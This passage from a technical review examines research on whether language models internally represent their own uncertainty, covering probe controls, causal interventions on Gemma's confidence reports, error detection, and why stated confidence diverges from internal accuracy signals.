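Choosing the best layer is also a kind of fitting, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 trivia questions just for that choice. Information about the answer can also leak into a probe's input. In an early version of the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, the software kept recording while the model wrote its answer, so probes meant to use only the question also had the output. They fixed the error and added an automatic check for it.

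### What the label decides

What a probe measures depends on its label as much as on the activations. Suppose three models each answer the question about the third president of the United States thirty times.

| Thirty answers | Most likely answer | Accuracy over samples | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thomas Jefferson" every time | Right | 1 | 0 |
| "Thomas Jefferson" 12 times, otherwise many different names | Right | 0.4 | High |
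| "James Monroe" every time | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

A probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would, like semantic entropy itself, miss errors that a model repeats, such as those of the third model. A probe trained on correctness is meant to catch such errors, but its target depends on the model, the world and the answer key. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) mentions a key that lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a model that answers "mathematics" would count as wrong.

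Some labels do not depend on what the model knows. Seo and colleagues criticise a dataset that contrasts answerable questions with ones it labels unanswerable, such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" Anyone who understands the questions can tell the two kinds apart, so a probe that separates them is not evidence that the model has self-knowledge.

Probes can also predict different things from the same activations. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) read the activations just before the answer to multiple-choice questions. One set of probes predicted which option the model would choose, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. Another predicted which option was correct, with AUROCs between 0.855 and 0.992, but neither result measures confidence.

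### Where the signal is strongest

Apart from Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), early probes often predicted truth rather than uncertainty. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used a model's internal state to predict whether statements were true, including statements the model had generated. In June 2024, Kossen and colleagues used probes to predict semantic entropy. In October 2024, Orgad, Toker and colleagues, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, returned to predicting correctness and examined at which token it is easiest to predict.

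Probes detected a strong signal right after the question. It weakened as the model began to write, then peaked at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.85 at the answer. On mathematics it rose from 0.72 to 0.92. A probe at the end of the question can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, so it must rely on how likely the model is to get that question right.

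Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained a probe to recognise each pattern. Across four models, the probes were much better at detecting that a model had no settled answer than that its settled answer was wrong. AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions where the model gave more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where it mostly gave the same wrong answer.

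### Predicting success from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on one kind of question works on others. They used six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and trained each probe at the last token of trivia questions. The other test sets covered the birth years of notable people, which countries cities are in, Olympic gold medals, simple arithmetic, and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

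For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on embeddings of the questions, vectors that a separate OpenAI model computes from the text. This classifier has no access to the tested model's activations. They also asked each model to state its chance of answering correctly. The table averages their published AUROCs over the six models.

| Test questions | Question embeddings | Stated confidence | Probe |
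|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used for training) | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Cities | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Olympic medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| GSM8K | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

On trivia, the embedding classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. A good result on familiar questions is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects anything specific to the model, since a classifier given only the question can do as well or better. On new topics, excluding GSM8K, the probe beat the embedding classifier in 23 of 24 comparisons. The embedding classifier fell below chance on simple arithmetic, so the cues it had learned from trivia were misleading there.

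This makes a purely trivia-specific shortcut unlikely, but the probe could still rely on information that isn't private to the model, such as how famous a person is. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the correct birth years with the highest scores were those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. An observer could use fame to make similar predictions.

The "I don't know" answers are better evidence that the scores reflect uncertainty. Some models answered this way even though the prompt pressed them for a specific answer, and those questions had even lower scores than the ones the models got wrong. The training labels don't explain this difference, because both kinds of response were labeled incorrect.

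No single direction seems to work for all tasks. Probes trained on trivia questions performed close to chance on GSM8K, although probes trained on GSM8K did reasonably well. The directions learned from the smaller datasets were also mostly orthogonal to one another.

### Recall and truth

Fame is also central to an objection in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025). The paper argues that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true. A model may wrongly say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together. For the obscure Brenda Johnston, it may name Portland without any such association.

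To separate these errors, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its output probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was greater than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. The researchers then tested how well several signals distinguish each type of error from correct answers.

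| Signal (LLaMA-3-8B) | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe of attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The page-view result is the hardest to reconcile with treating probes as evidence of self-knowledge. Page views come from outside the model, yet they detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do. Associated errors are also more common when the subject is well known, making up 29% of all errors among the most popular subjects and about 1% among the least popular.

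Part of the contrast follows from the definitions. An unassociated error is one in which the model makes little use of the subject's name, and the probes read activations that reflect this use. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this overlap for attention, but note that interventions elsewhere in the model gave the same pattern. The last-token probe also picked up some information about associated errors (AUROC 0.69).

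The objection is stronger against probes of truth than against probes of uncertainty. If a model firmly associates Obama with Chicago, a good measure of its uncertainty should be low, even though the answer is wrong. This fits both the output probabilities, which were about as concentrated for associated errors as for correct answers, and the low AUROC that Orgad and colleagues found for consistent errors. A signal of whether the model has anything to recall is close to what many people mean by knowing what one doesn't know, but it does not protect against misconceptions.

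*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) adds that when a model has the relevant fact, signs of truthfulness depend mostly on information that flows from the question to the answer. When it lacks the fact, they come from patterns in the answer it has written, which a question-only probe can't detect.

### Is the probe reading the question?

Seo and colleagues divide the information in an activation vector into two parts. Question-side information, such as the topic, is available to any competent reader. Model-side information concerns the model itself, for example whether it has stored the relevant fact. If a model is good at science and poor at history, a probe can predict many of its errors by recognising history questions. The probe can also learn that yes-or-no questions are easy to guess correctly.

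On a biomedical dataset, Kossen and colleagues' probe for Llama-2-7B reached very high AUROCs even in the early layers. They suspect that it used a shortcut of this kind by learning to recognise yes-or-no questions, which allow fewer possible answers and so tend to have lower entropy.

To estimate the model-side contribution, Seo and colleagues subtract what the question alone can achieve:

A(model side) ≈ A(both) − A(question side)

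where A is the predictive performance with the information in brackets. The subtraction assumes that the two contributions add up. In practice they overlap, because a model often lacks knowledge precisely on topics that look difficult from the outside, and the formula then credits the whole overlap to the question. It is a cautious estimate of self-knowledge rather than a clean separation.

Ghosh and colleagues compared their probes with a classifier of the question. The probes read the last token of the prompt and predicted whether the semantic entropy of ten answers would be above the median for that model and question set. This entropy measures disagreement between the answers, and splitting at the median labeled half of the questions in each set uncertain, however consistent the model was overall.

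The study's three controls included a shuffled-label control, in which Ghosh and colleagues refitted the probe 20 times with the labels in random order. This shows how well a probe can do by fitting chance patterns, which is a real risk when there are more activation values than training questions. The embedding-layer control used the vector at the last token before any layer had processed it. That vector contains nothing specific to the question, so a probe should score close to 0.5. The probe scored 0.634 for one combination of model and question set, so they excluded that combination.

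The third control was a bag-of-words classifier, which contains no language model. It uses the words of the prompt but not their order, and gives rare words more weight. A probe had to beat this classifier at one or more layers to enter the comparison, and 24 of 28 combinations passed all the tests. Ghosh and colleagues then looked for the onset, the first depth at which the probe's AUROC was at least 0.65 and remained so at the next depth they measured. The AUROCs below are averages of the published values.

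| | Factual recall (11 combinations) | Mathematics (13 combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Average onset, as a share of the model's depth | 7% | 28% |
| AUROC of the word classifier | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| AUROC of the probe at its onset | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| AUROC of the probe at its best layer | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Probe beats the word classifier at its onset | 2 of 11 | 9 of 13 |

On factual recall, most probes passed the threshold after only one or two layers. The word classifier did better than the early probe in 9 of the 11 recall combinations. Across all 24 combinations, it did better in 12 and tied in one. After one or two layers, the last token's representation probably contains little more than a rough mixture of the question's words, which is enough to make the same predictions. The early probes' success therefore need not mean that the models already represent whether they know a fact.

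The early probes only match the classifier, so they are no evidence of anything beyond the cues it uses, though equal performance doesn't prove that they use the same cues. The best layers beat the classifier in all 24 combinations, but the entry test guaranteed this result. Choosing the best of 21 depths also inflates the probe's score, particularly with only about 100 questions per combination.

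The GSM8K results are better evidence that a probe can read something the model computes. There, the word classifier scored only 0.50 to 0.63. The probes passed 0.65 much later, at 30% to 60% of the model's depth, though their best AUROCs were modest, at 0.68 to 0.75.

A different control keeps the question fixed and changes how easy it is for the model to answer. Kossen and colleagues paired each trivia question with a passage containing the answer. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although it hadn't been trained on such passages. The question's topic can't explain the change, but an outside reader could also see that the passage made the question easier, so the experiment doesn't isolate private information either.

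Researchers can also choose questions whose wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this for a different target, the capabilities a request needs. On ordinary requests, a probe of Llama 3.1 8B was right 94% of the time and a bag-of-words classifier 83%. On 220 deceptive requests, they were right 60% and 39% of the time. The equivalent for uncertainty would be obscure-sounding questions that the model can answer and familiar-sounding ones that it can't. An even stricter comparison would be with a probe trained on another model's activations for the same questions.

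### Information that the model may not use

Even if a probe detects the model's own uncertainty, that doesn't show that the model uses it. The experimenter fits the probe's weights using labels, while the model's later layers have their own weights and may ignore the direction the probe found.

Orgad and colleagues found cases in which the model made poor use of such information when answering. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select the one most likely to be correct. For some types of error, including questions that the model mostly got wrong, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. The activations thus helped to identify the right answer, even though the model usually gave another one. Some of the gain may reflect what the probe learned from its labels about correct answers in that dataset, rather than knowledge that the model failed to express.

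Training can teach a model to act on the difference between having and lacking something to recall. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors. It then refused 82% of new questions of this kind, but also 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind. These results don't show that the original model already acted on this difference.

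The same caution applies to the low scores of "I don't know" answers. The direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found may help cause those answers, or the scores and the answers may both depend on something else, such as how familiar the subject is. Testing this requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes too, as in the steering and patching experiments at the post-answer position.

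### Do probes survive a change of data or prompt?

Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. The probes did little better on the other datasets than a simple score based on output probabilities, except between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a general signal because Orgad and colleagues replaced every value below 0.5 with its mirror image, so 0.4 became 0.6 and no result could fall below chance.

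The label a probe is trained on also affects how well it works on new tasks. When Kossen and colleagues tested probes on a task left out of training, those trained on semantic entropy detected errors better than those trained on correctness, by an average of 2.2 to 10.5 AUROC points depending on the model and the length of the answers. On tasks included in training, the two performed about equally. One explanation they offer is that entropy is a property of the model, while a probe trained on correctness may learn which topics are easy in its training data.

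Changing the prompt is the more relevant test for confidence formats, but there is less evidence on it. Bakker and Louizos describe their probes as robust to such changes. But most of those probes predict something other than uncertainty, such as the correct option or whether a reply is safe, so the result is only a rough guide to how uncertainty probes would behave. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), which compares uncertainty probes, notes that a prompt can alter both a model's confidence and the activations these probes read. It also finds that the features that work best on familiar data are not the ones that transfer best.

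A probe can fail on new data even when the signal is still there. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), probes trained on one type of data did worse on another, but new probes trained on the second type worked well, so the information was still present but related differently to the activations. If a new prompt has the same effect, a probe trained under one confidence format can't be a fixed standard for judging another. A different score could mean either that the model's uncertainty has changed or that the probe no longer measures it correctly.

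## Is stated confidence retrieved from an earlier state or computed on request?

Probes do not show whether a model uses its information about uncertainty when it states its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by changing a model's activations and measuring the effect on its stated confidence. Most of their experiments use trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model that answered 77.4% of the questions correctly.

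### Two hypotheses and one newline

A model may evaluate its answer before it is asked for its confidence (the cached retrieval hypothesis) or only after it is asked (the just-in-time hypothesis).

The order of the tokens makes it possible to tell retrieval from computation on request. The prompt contains the question, the answer, a newline and then the request, which lists ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain" and ends in a colon. The model then writes the name of a class. Each name begins with a different token, so the first token identifies the class.

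The post-answer position is the newline after the answer. The model's computation there can't use later tokens, so a later request can't have produced any confidence estimate found there.

The answers came from an earlier run, in which the confidence instructions were at the start of the prompt. Activations at the newline after each answer could already reflect the request, so Kumaran and colleagues pasted the answers into a new prompt that put the request last. They point out that a transformer computes the same activations for text it reads as for text it writes, but this holds only if all the preceding text is identical, and here it was not. The new prompt also begins by introducing a question and the model's earlier answer, which could hint at a review. So the experiments concern a state that forms when Gemma reads an answer presented as its own, before the prompt mentions confidence.

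### Steering, patching and noising

For the steering experiment, Kumaran and colleagues took 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the difference between the two groups is not simply the difference between right and wrong. They subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first and added a multiple of the result to new activations r:

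v = μ(high) − μ(low)

r̃ = r + αv

They scaled v to 3% of the size of the residual stream and mostly set α to 2 or 5. For low-confidence steering, they reversed the direction.

Steering at the colon should work under either hypothesis, but only retrieval predicts an effect at the newline. Retrieval also predicts that the newline matters in earlier layers than the colon does.

The results fit retrieval. Steering at the newline moved the ratings in the intended direction, most strongly at layers 21 to 25, while steering at the colon worked best at later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the newline, used as a control, had no effect. Steering at the last token of the answer also worked. That token cannot contain information from the request either, but because it is part of the answer, changing it may change what the model is rating.

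Large artificial changes can disrupt a model without revealing how it normally works. In the stronger steering by Kumaran and colleagues, the cosine similarity between steered and original activations at the newline was 0.992 to 0.994, below the 0.998 to 1.000 range that contains 90% of natural pairs. Their argument that the changes stayed within the natural variation between questions is therefore not quite right for this steering. However, steering distorted the control token about as much without affecting the reported confidence, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the effect at the newline.

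The patching experiment tested whether the newline contains enough information to restore a rating. Overwriting the answer tokens brought 200 high ratings down to the lowest class. For each position and layer they restored, Kumaran and colleagues then calculated

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

At layer 25, restoring the newline recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, and restoring the control token recovered −1.4%. Restoring the colon after layer 30 recovered nearly all of the lost confidence, as expected under either hypothesis.

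A recovery of 24.3% leaves most of the effect unexplained. Kumaran and colleagues reply that they restored only one layer at one position while the damaged answer still affected all the others, and that models usually rely on several overlapping mechanisms. This is reasonable, but it means the experiment can't show how much of a normal report comes from the newline.

In the reverse test, noising, the researchers left the answer intact and replaced the activations at the newline with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence cases. If the reported confidence depends on information stored there, it should change. It changed only partly, with the largest effect again at layer 25. The same replacement at the control token had no effect.

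### Swapping states between questions

Another weakness of patching is that the restored newline might only carry information about which answer the model gave, and the model could then rate that answer on request. To rule this out, Kumaran and colleagues swapped newline activations between questions.

Suppose Gemma is almost certain that Thomas Jefferson was the third president and very unsure of its answer to a question about a river. The experimenter leaves the text about Jefferson unchanged but replaces the activations at its newline with those from the river question. If the newline only identifies the answer, this should cause about as much disruption as a swap with another question that Gemma was sure of. If the newline carries confidence, the confidence rating for the Jefferson answer should fall.

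The experiment used 400 high-confidence and 400 low-confidence recipients, each of which received activations from both kinds of donor. Only 221 distinct low-confidence cases were available, so some appeared more than once. The researchers matched donors and recipients by question and answer length. Low-confidence donors lowered the ratings of high-confidence recipients, and high-confidence donors raised the ratings of low-confidence ones. Both shifts exceeded the disruption caused by swaps within the same group. The effect was greatest at layer 26, and swaps at the control token did not produce it.

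This is the strongest result for retrieval, because information about one answer can't explain why that answer's activations raise or lower an unrelated rating.

### Tracing the route

Attention blocking sets the attention weight between two positions to zero, so that one cannot draw information directly from the other. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer should prevent the model from computing confidence on request at the colon, while blocking the colon's attention to the newline should prevent the model from retrieving confidence stored there.

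Kumaran and colleagues used both the long prompt with the ten classes and a very short one that asks for a digit from 0 to 9. The table shows how often the first token of the report changed.

| Blocked connection | Long prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Colon to control token | about 10% | about 10% |
| Colon to question and answer | about 10% | about 10% |
| Colon to newline | no effect beyond the control | about 21% |
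| Newline to answer | – | about 20% |
| All later tokens to newline | 20% | – |
| All later tokens to last answer token | 50% | – |
| The same, but the newline keeps its access | 20% | – |
| All later tokens to whole answer | 70% | – |
| The same, but the newline keeps its access | 40% | – |

With the short prompt, the newline needed access to the answer at layers 22 to 28, and the colon needed access to the newline at layers 30 to 36. Direct access to the question and answer made no difference at the colon. This suggests that information moves from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

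With the long prompt, information can travel from the newline to the colon through the more than one hundred tokens between them. This could explain why blocking the direct path had no effect, a result that would otherwise count against retrieval. When Kumaran and colleagues cut all later tokens off from the newline, 20% of the reports changed, which supports this explanation.

But the same detour weakens the case against just-in-time computation. The tokens in between are part of the request, so the model could use the answer to compute a rating at those tokens and pass it to the colon, which would then not need access to the answer. In the last rows of the table, cutting every later token off from the whole answer changed 70% of the reports, and letting the newline keep its access reduced this to 40%. The newline therefore carries much of the information the report needs, but other routes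 matter too. Those routes may transmit an evaluation stored at the last answer token or involve new computation during the request.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that their results rule out just-in-time computation. The blocking results rule out computation at the colon as a major source of the report, but they don't rule it out at every position after the request. Elsewhere, Kumaran and colleagues more cautiously call cached retrieval the dominant pathway rather than the only one. A recovery of 24.3% and a change in about one report in five don't establish even that. The interventions do establish that the request need not create the state, because a change at a position that cannot depend on the request shifts the report in a predictable direction.

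### What the stored state contains

One possibility is that the newline stores a summary of the token probabilities, so that verbal confidence would be token confidence in other words. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by partitioning the variance of verbal confidence. R² is the share of the variance that a regression can predict, here on questions not used to fit it. They compared a regression on token probabilities alone with one that also includes the activations:

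R²(unique) = R²(both) − R²(token probabilities)

The analysis summarized the token probabilities with six indices: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance of the answer's log-probabilities, and the log-probabilities of its first and last tokens. All six together explained 10.0% of the variance. The minimum alone explained 10.1%, so the other five added nothing. Activations at the newline explained a further 38.0%.

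This makes it unlikely that verbal confidence is a simple readout of token probabilities, although the exact figure of 38.0% should not be given much weight. The two regressions together imply that about 48% of the variance is predictable, but another analysis of the same position, with a different probe setting, gives about 75%. The 38.0% also comes from layer 40, where the colon position has already received most of the information it takes from the newline, so it does not measure how much of the report the stored state causes.

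A high R² at the newline would also be weak evidence without the interventions, because probes could decode confidence from the control token too, even though steering, patching, noising and swaps all failed there.

Gemma's reports were not perfectly repeatable either. Its ratings of the same answers had a correlation of 0.63 between the run with the confidence instructions first and the run with them last. If the model retrieves a stored estimate, either that estimate or the way the model converts it into a rating still depends on the surrounding text.

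### First-order and second-order confidence

Neuroscientists who study decisions distinguish two accounts of confidence. In a first-order account, the signal that selects an answer also determines confidence in it. For a language model, this signal would be the token probabilities. In a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the answer, so confidence can be low even when the first signal strongly favoured that answer.

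A person may recall a name quickly and then, on hearing it, recognize that it is wrong. Similarly, the newline comes after the complete answer, so the model can compare the question and answer there instead of producing the answer one token at a time.

To compare the accounts, Kumaran and colleagues intervened at the last token before the answer, whose activations produce the probabilities for the first answer token. If verbal confidence is a readout of the signal that generates the answer, changing these activations should change it, but steering, patching and noising had no effect. A probe at this position explained about 20% of the variance in verbal confidence, so some relevant information was present, but it did not seem to affect the stated confidence. The test covers only the first token of an answer, and later tokens have their own probabilities. Combined with the variance results,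 it still favours a second-order account.

Token probabilities can still be a good confidence signal. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, gave four models that accept images simple choices, such as which of two patches has the higher contrast, and measured the difference between the two options' logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities). Among images of equal difficulty, choices with a larger difference were more often correct. As the images became easier, the difference generally rose for correct choices and fell for errors. A decision driven by a single noisy signal would produce this pattern, because an error on an easy image occurs only when the noise pushes the signal just past the decision boundary. The same pattern appeared when models compared the populations of two cities.

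These results support a first-order signal in the logits, and the earlier ones support a second-order signal in the verbal reports. A model can have both, as the paper suggests. But the experiments used different tasks and measures, so they can't show when the two signals disagree or which has more influence when they do.

### Detecting errors

If the newline holds an evaluation of the answer, the model should be able to use it for more than confidence ratings. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its own answers, asked it to judge them correct or incorrect with a single letter, and then let it answer again. Gemma judged 98% of its correct answers to be correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt.

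The paper treats error detection as evidence against a first-order account because a system always has the highest confidence in the answer it selects. This argument is too strong, since a first-order system could still report that its selected answer is probably wrong. For example, if a model gives "Jefferson" a probability of 0.4 and four other presidents 0.15 each, Jefferson is the best choice but is more likely to be wrong than right.

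The comparison of signals is more convincing. Among wrong answers, token probabilities predicted which ones Gemma would reject only at about chance level. Verbal confidence from the earlier run predicted rejection with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.74, depending on the analysis. A probe at the newline, using activations from before the instruction to check the answer, reached 0.958. A classifier based on the words and length of the question and answer scored close to chance (0.564 on all answers), so the probe was not relying on simple features of the text.

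The causal experiments repeat the earlier pattern, except that noising the newline alone had no effect. The measure is d′, which is 0 when a model accepts right and wrong answers equally often and grows as it separates them better. Averaging out the answer reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the newline at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Noising the last answer token severely reduced d′ in the early and middle layers, and noising both positions reduced it further at some layers. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 with only the last answer token noised and 0.31 with both.

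The newline can supply most of what Gemma needs to detect an error, but Gemma doesn't depend on it. The last answer token apparently carries the same information. The stored state therefore isn't a single position that the model fills after every answer and later reads.

In a further experiment, Gemma judged answers that another model had written, presented as a candidate's answers.

| Wrong answer shown to Gemma | Accepted as correct | d′ |
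|---|---|---|
| Its own | 59% | 1.78 |
| Plausible alternative | 31% | 2.57 |
| Clearly wrong but on topic | 11% | 3.07 |
| Unrelated to the question | 2% | 5.08 |

A probe trained on Gemma's own answers also worked on the other model's easy wrong answers. Gemma did not produce those answers, so the evaluation can't be merely a record of how it produced them. Performance was worse on Gemma's own errors, but this need not indicate a bias towards itself. Gemma could answer most of the questions correctly, which makes another model's wrong answers easy to reject, whereas its own errors come from the questions that were hard for it.

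The state may also contain information about whether Gemma can correct an error. Among 856 errors where Gemma changed its answer, verbal confidence did not predict whether the new answer would be correct (AUROC 0.524), while the newline probe predicted it weakly (0.614). The probes did much better on the other model's answers (0.81 to 0.86), but many of those cases probably just test whether Gemma already knew the answer.

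### Other formats, tasks and models

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the main interventions with a 0–100 scale, with mathematics problems, with multiple-choice questions and with Qwen 2.5 7B. Each time, the newline affected the report and the control token did not. Steering was weaker in Qwen, which rarely used the ends of the scale, so the researchers had to compare answers it rated "Likely" with those it rated "Unlikely". On multiple-choice questions, swaps had a clear effect in only one direction, probably because most ratings were already high. The error-detection results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B, including the finding that noising the newline alone does little.

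The prompts in these experiments told the models not to explain their ratings. This makes the flow of information easier to trace, but many people now use models that reason at length. Kumaran and colleagues therefore tested Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model from Mistral AI. It wrote out its reasoning, gave an answer and then rated its confidence. Patching and swaps at the newline worked, but noising did not. Probes found information about confidence throughout the reasoning, with more towards the end, so the model could probably get it from there when the newline was noised. Magistral also gave the top rating in about 92% of cases, which left few low-confidence cases to study.

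Even Magistral had no opportunity to reason between its answer and its rating. A model that can write "I'm not sure about the date" before giving its rating can compute something new after the request and read it back. Podolak and Verma (2025) found in *Read Your Own Mind* that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it answered and then rated its confidence, and that forcing it to reason at length before answering greatly improved the rating. This is compatible with cached retrieval, since longer reasoning could improve the state that the model stores. But it does mean that results from prompts without reasoning may be weak evidence of how a reasoning model arrives at its rating when it can reason about it first.

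*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some of a model's stated confidence is computed at the last step before the report. The researchers examined wrong answers from two models with 3 billion parameters. They replaced each wrong answer with the correct one, selected the cases in which this sharply lowered the model's preference for high confidence numbers, and traced which components were responsible. A small set, mainly in the middle and late layers, pushed the rating up at the final position before the report. Removing the connections they identified eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers.

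According to Zhao and colleagues, these components respond to the answer but hardly to whether it is correct, and they are largely the same for different sets of questions. This seems more like a general tendency towards high numbers than retrieval of an evaluation. But the model could also retrieve an estimate from earlier positions, which late components then inflate. The experiments can't settle this, because they included interventions on components only at the final position and only cases where the true answer made the model less confident. They do show that even a good stored evaluation may not reach the user unchanged.

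### What is the state about?

The interventions show that later positions use the model's evaluation. They do not show that the model stores it for later use, although the word "cached" suggests this. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two reasons why activations may be useful at later positions. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because later positions will need it. With "breadcrumbs", what the model computes to predict the next token happens to be useful later as well. The paper found little pre-caching in GPT-2, a small model, and more in larger models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found evidence for breadcrumbs in Gemma 2. An evaluation at the newline could be a breadcrumb, because what follows an answer in ordinary text often depends on whether the answer was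 good. Neither paper tested confidence reports, and retrieval would work the same way whether the evaluation was pre-cached or a breadcrumb.

What the evaluation measures is less clear. The steering direction separates high ratings from low ones, and the swaps transfer whatever distinguishes them. This could be an estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct, or it could be familiarity with the subject, since a model will usually be more confident about Jefferson than about an obscure river. The results with other people's wrong answers count against familiarity with the subject alone, because the judgement changed with the answer while the question stayed the same. But the evaluation could still measure how well the answer goes with the question, and a common misconception would also rate highly on that.

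Correlations with the error-detection probe suggest something similar. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of Gemma's later verdict on the answer, 0.60 with verbal confidence and 0.46 with correctness. This order is partly a result of training, because the researchers trained the probe to predict the verdict. Still, a state can predict what a model will say about an answer much better than it predicts whether the answer is true. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reports that activations at this position also predict whether the model will later commit to its answer or abstain.

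## Why does stated confidence differ from the internal signal of accuracy?

The confidence that a model states can be almost unrelated to how often it is right. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) asked ten open-weight models how well they would do on multiple-choice questions. The models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. But probes can often predict a model's accuracy quite well from its activations. To explain this gap, researchers have proposed that the stated confidence may not draw on the accuracy signal, that some components may push ratings up, or that the model may give too little weight to the answer it is rating.

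### Three prompts and two probes

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models have the information they need but don't use it when they rate themselves. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B with three prompts:

- The answer-only prompt asks the model to solve a problem and doesn't mention confidence.
- The confidence-only prompt asks how sure the model is, from 0 to 100, that it can solve the problem, and tells it not to solve it.
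- The joint prompt asks for both.

They read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. They measured accuracy on each question as the share of 50 sampled answers that were correct. They then trained a probe, using ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large weights), to predict this share from the activations under the answer-only prompt. In the base version of Qwen, the probe's predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.80. Another probe predicted stated confidence from the activations under the confidence-only prompt. On test questions, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

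Each probe's weight vector is a direction in activation space. The cosine between the two directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so they were nearly perpendicular. Miao and Ungar infer that the model represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it states, and they call poor calibration "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

### Perpendicular directions can carry related quantities

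The inference from the angle is weak. If u and v are two directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations h, the relation between the directions and the relation between the readouts uᵀh and vᵀh are

cosine = uᵀv / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

correlation = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

The two formulas give the same result for every pair of directions only if the activations vary equally in all directions and their components are uncorrelated. Suppose the activations consist of two features, each with variance 1, whose correlation is 0.6. If one probe reads only the first feature, u = (1, 0), and the other reads only the second, v = (0, 1), the directions are perpendicular but the readouts have a correlation of 0.6. If v is (−0.6, 1) instead, the readouts are uncorrelated even though the cosine between the directions is −0.51.

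A cosine near zero is also normal in a space with thousands of dimensions. In Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584-dimensional space, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02. Many different weight vectors can also predict the same quantity about equally well, so two accuracy probes trained on different halves of the questions might be far from parallel. Their cosine would be a better baseline than 1.

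Because a single direction for each quantity can miss shared structure, Miao and Ungar also compared ten directions for each. They fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process until they had ten. After they removed all ten accuracy directions, the activations no longer predicted accuracy, but they still predicted stated confidence with 96% to 99% of the original R². This is much better evidence than the angle between two single directions, because if stated confidence closely followed accuracy, it would have become hard to predict too.

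The accuracy and confidence readouts were somewhat related. The strongest correlation between any combination of the accuracy readouts and any combination of the confidence readouts was 0.40 at one layer and mostly between 0.23 and 0.36 at the others. The accuracy signal in this analysis was also fairly weak. The researchers had first compressed the activations to 200 dimensions, and the directions explained no more than about a third of the variance in accuracy, compared with 55% for the best probe. Some of the missing information could overlap with stated confidence.

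### Does solving the problem reverse the relation?

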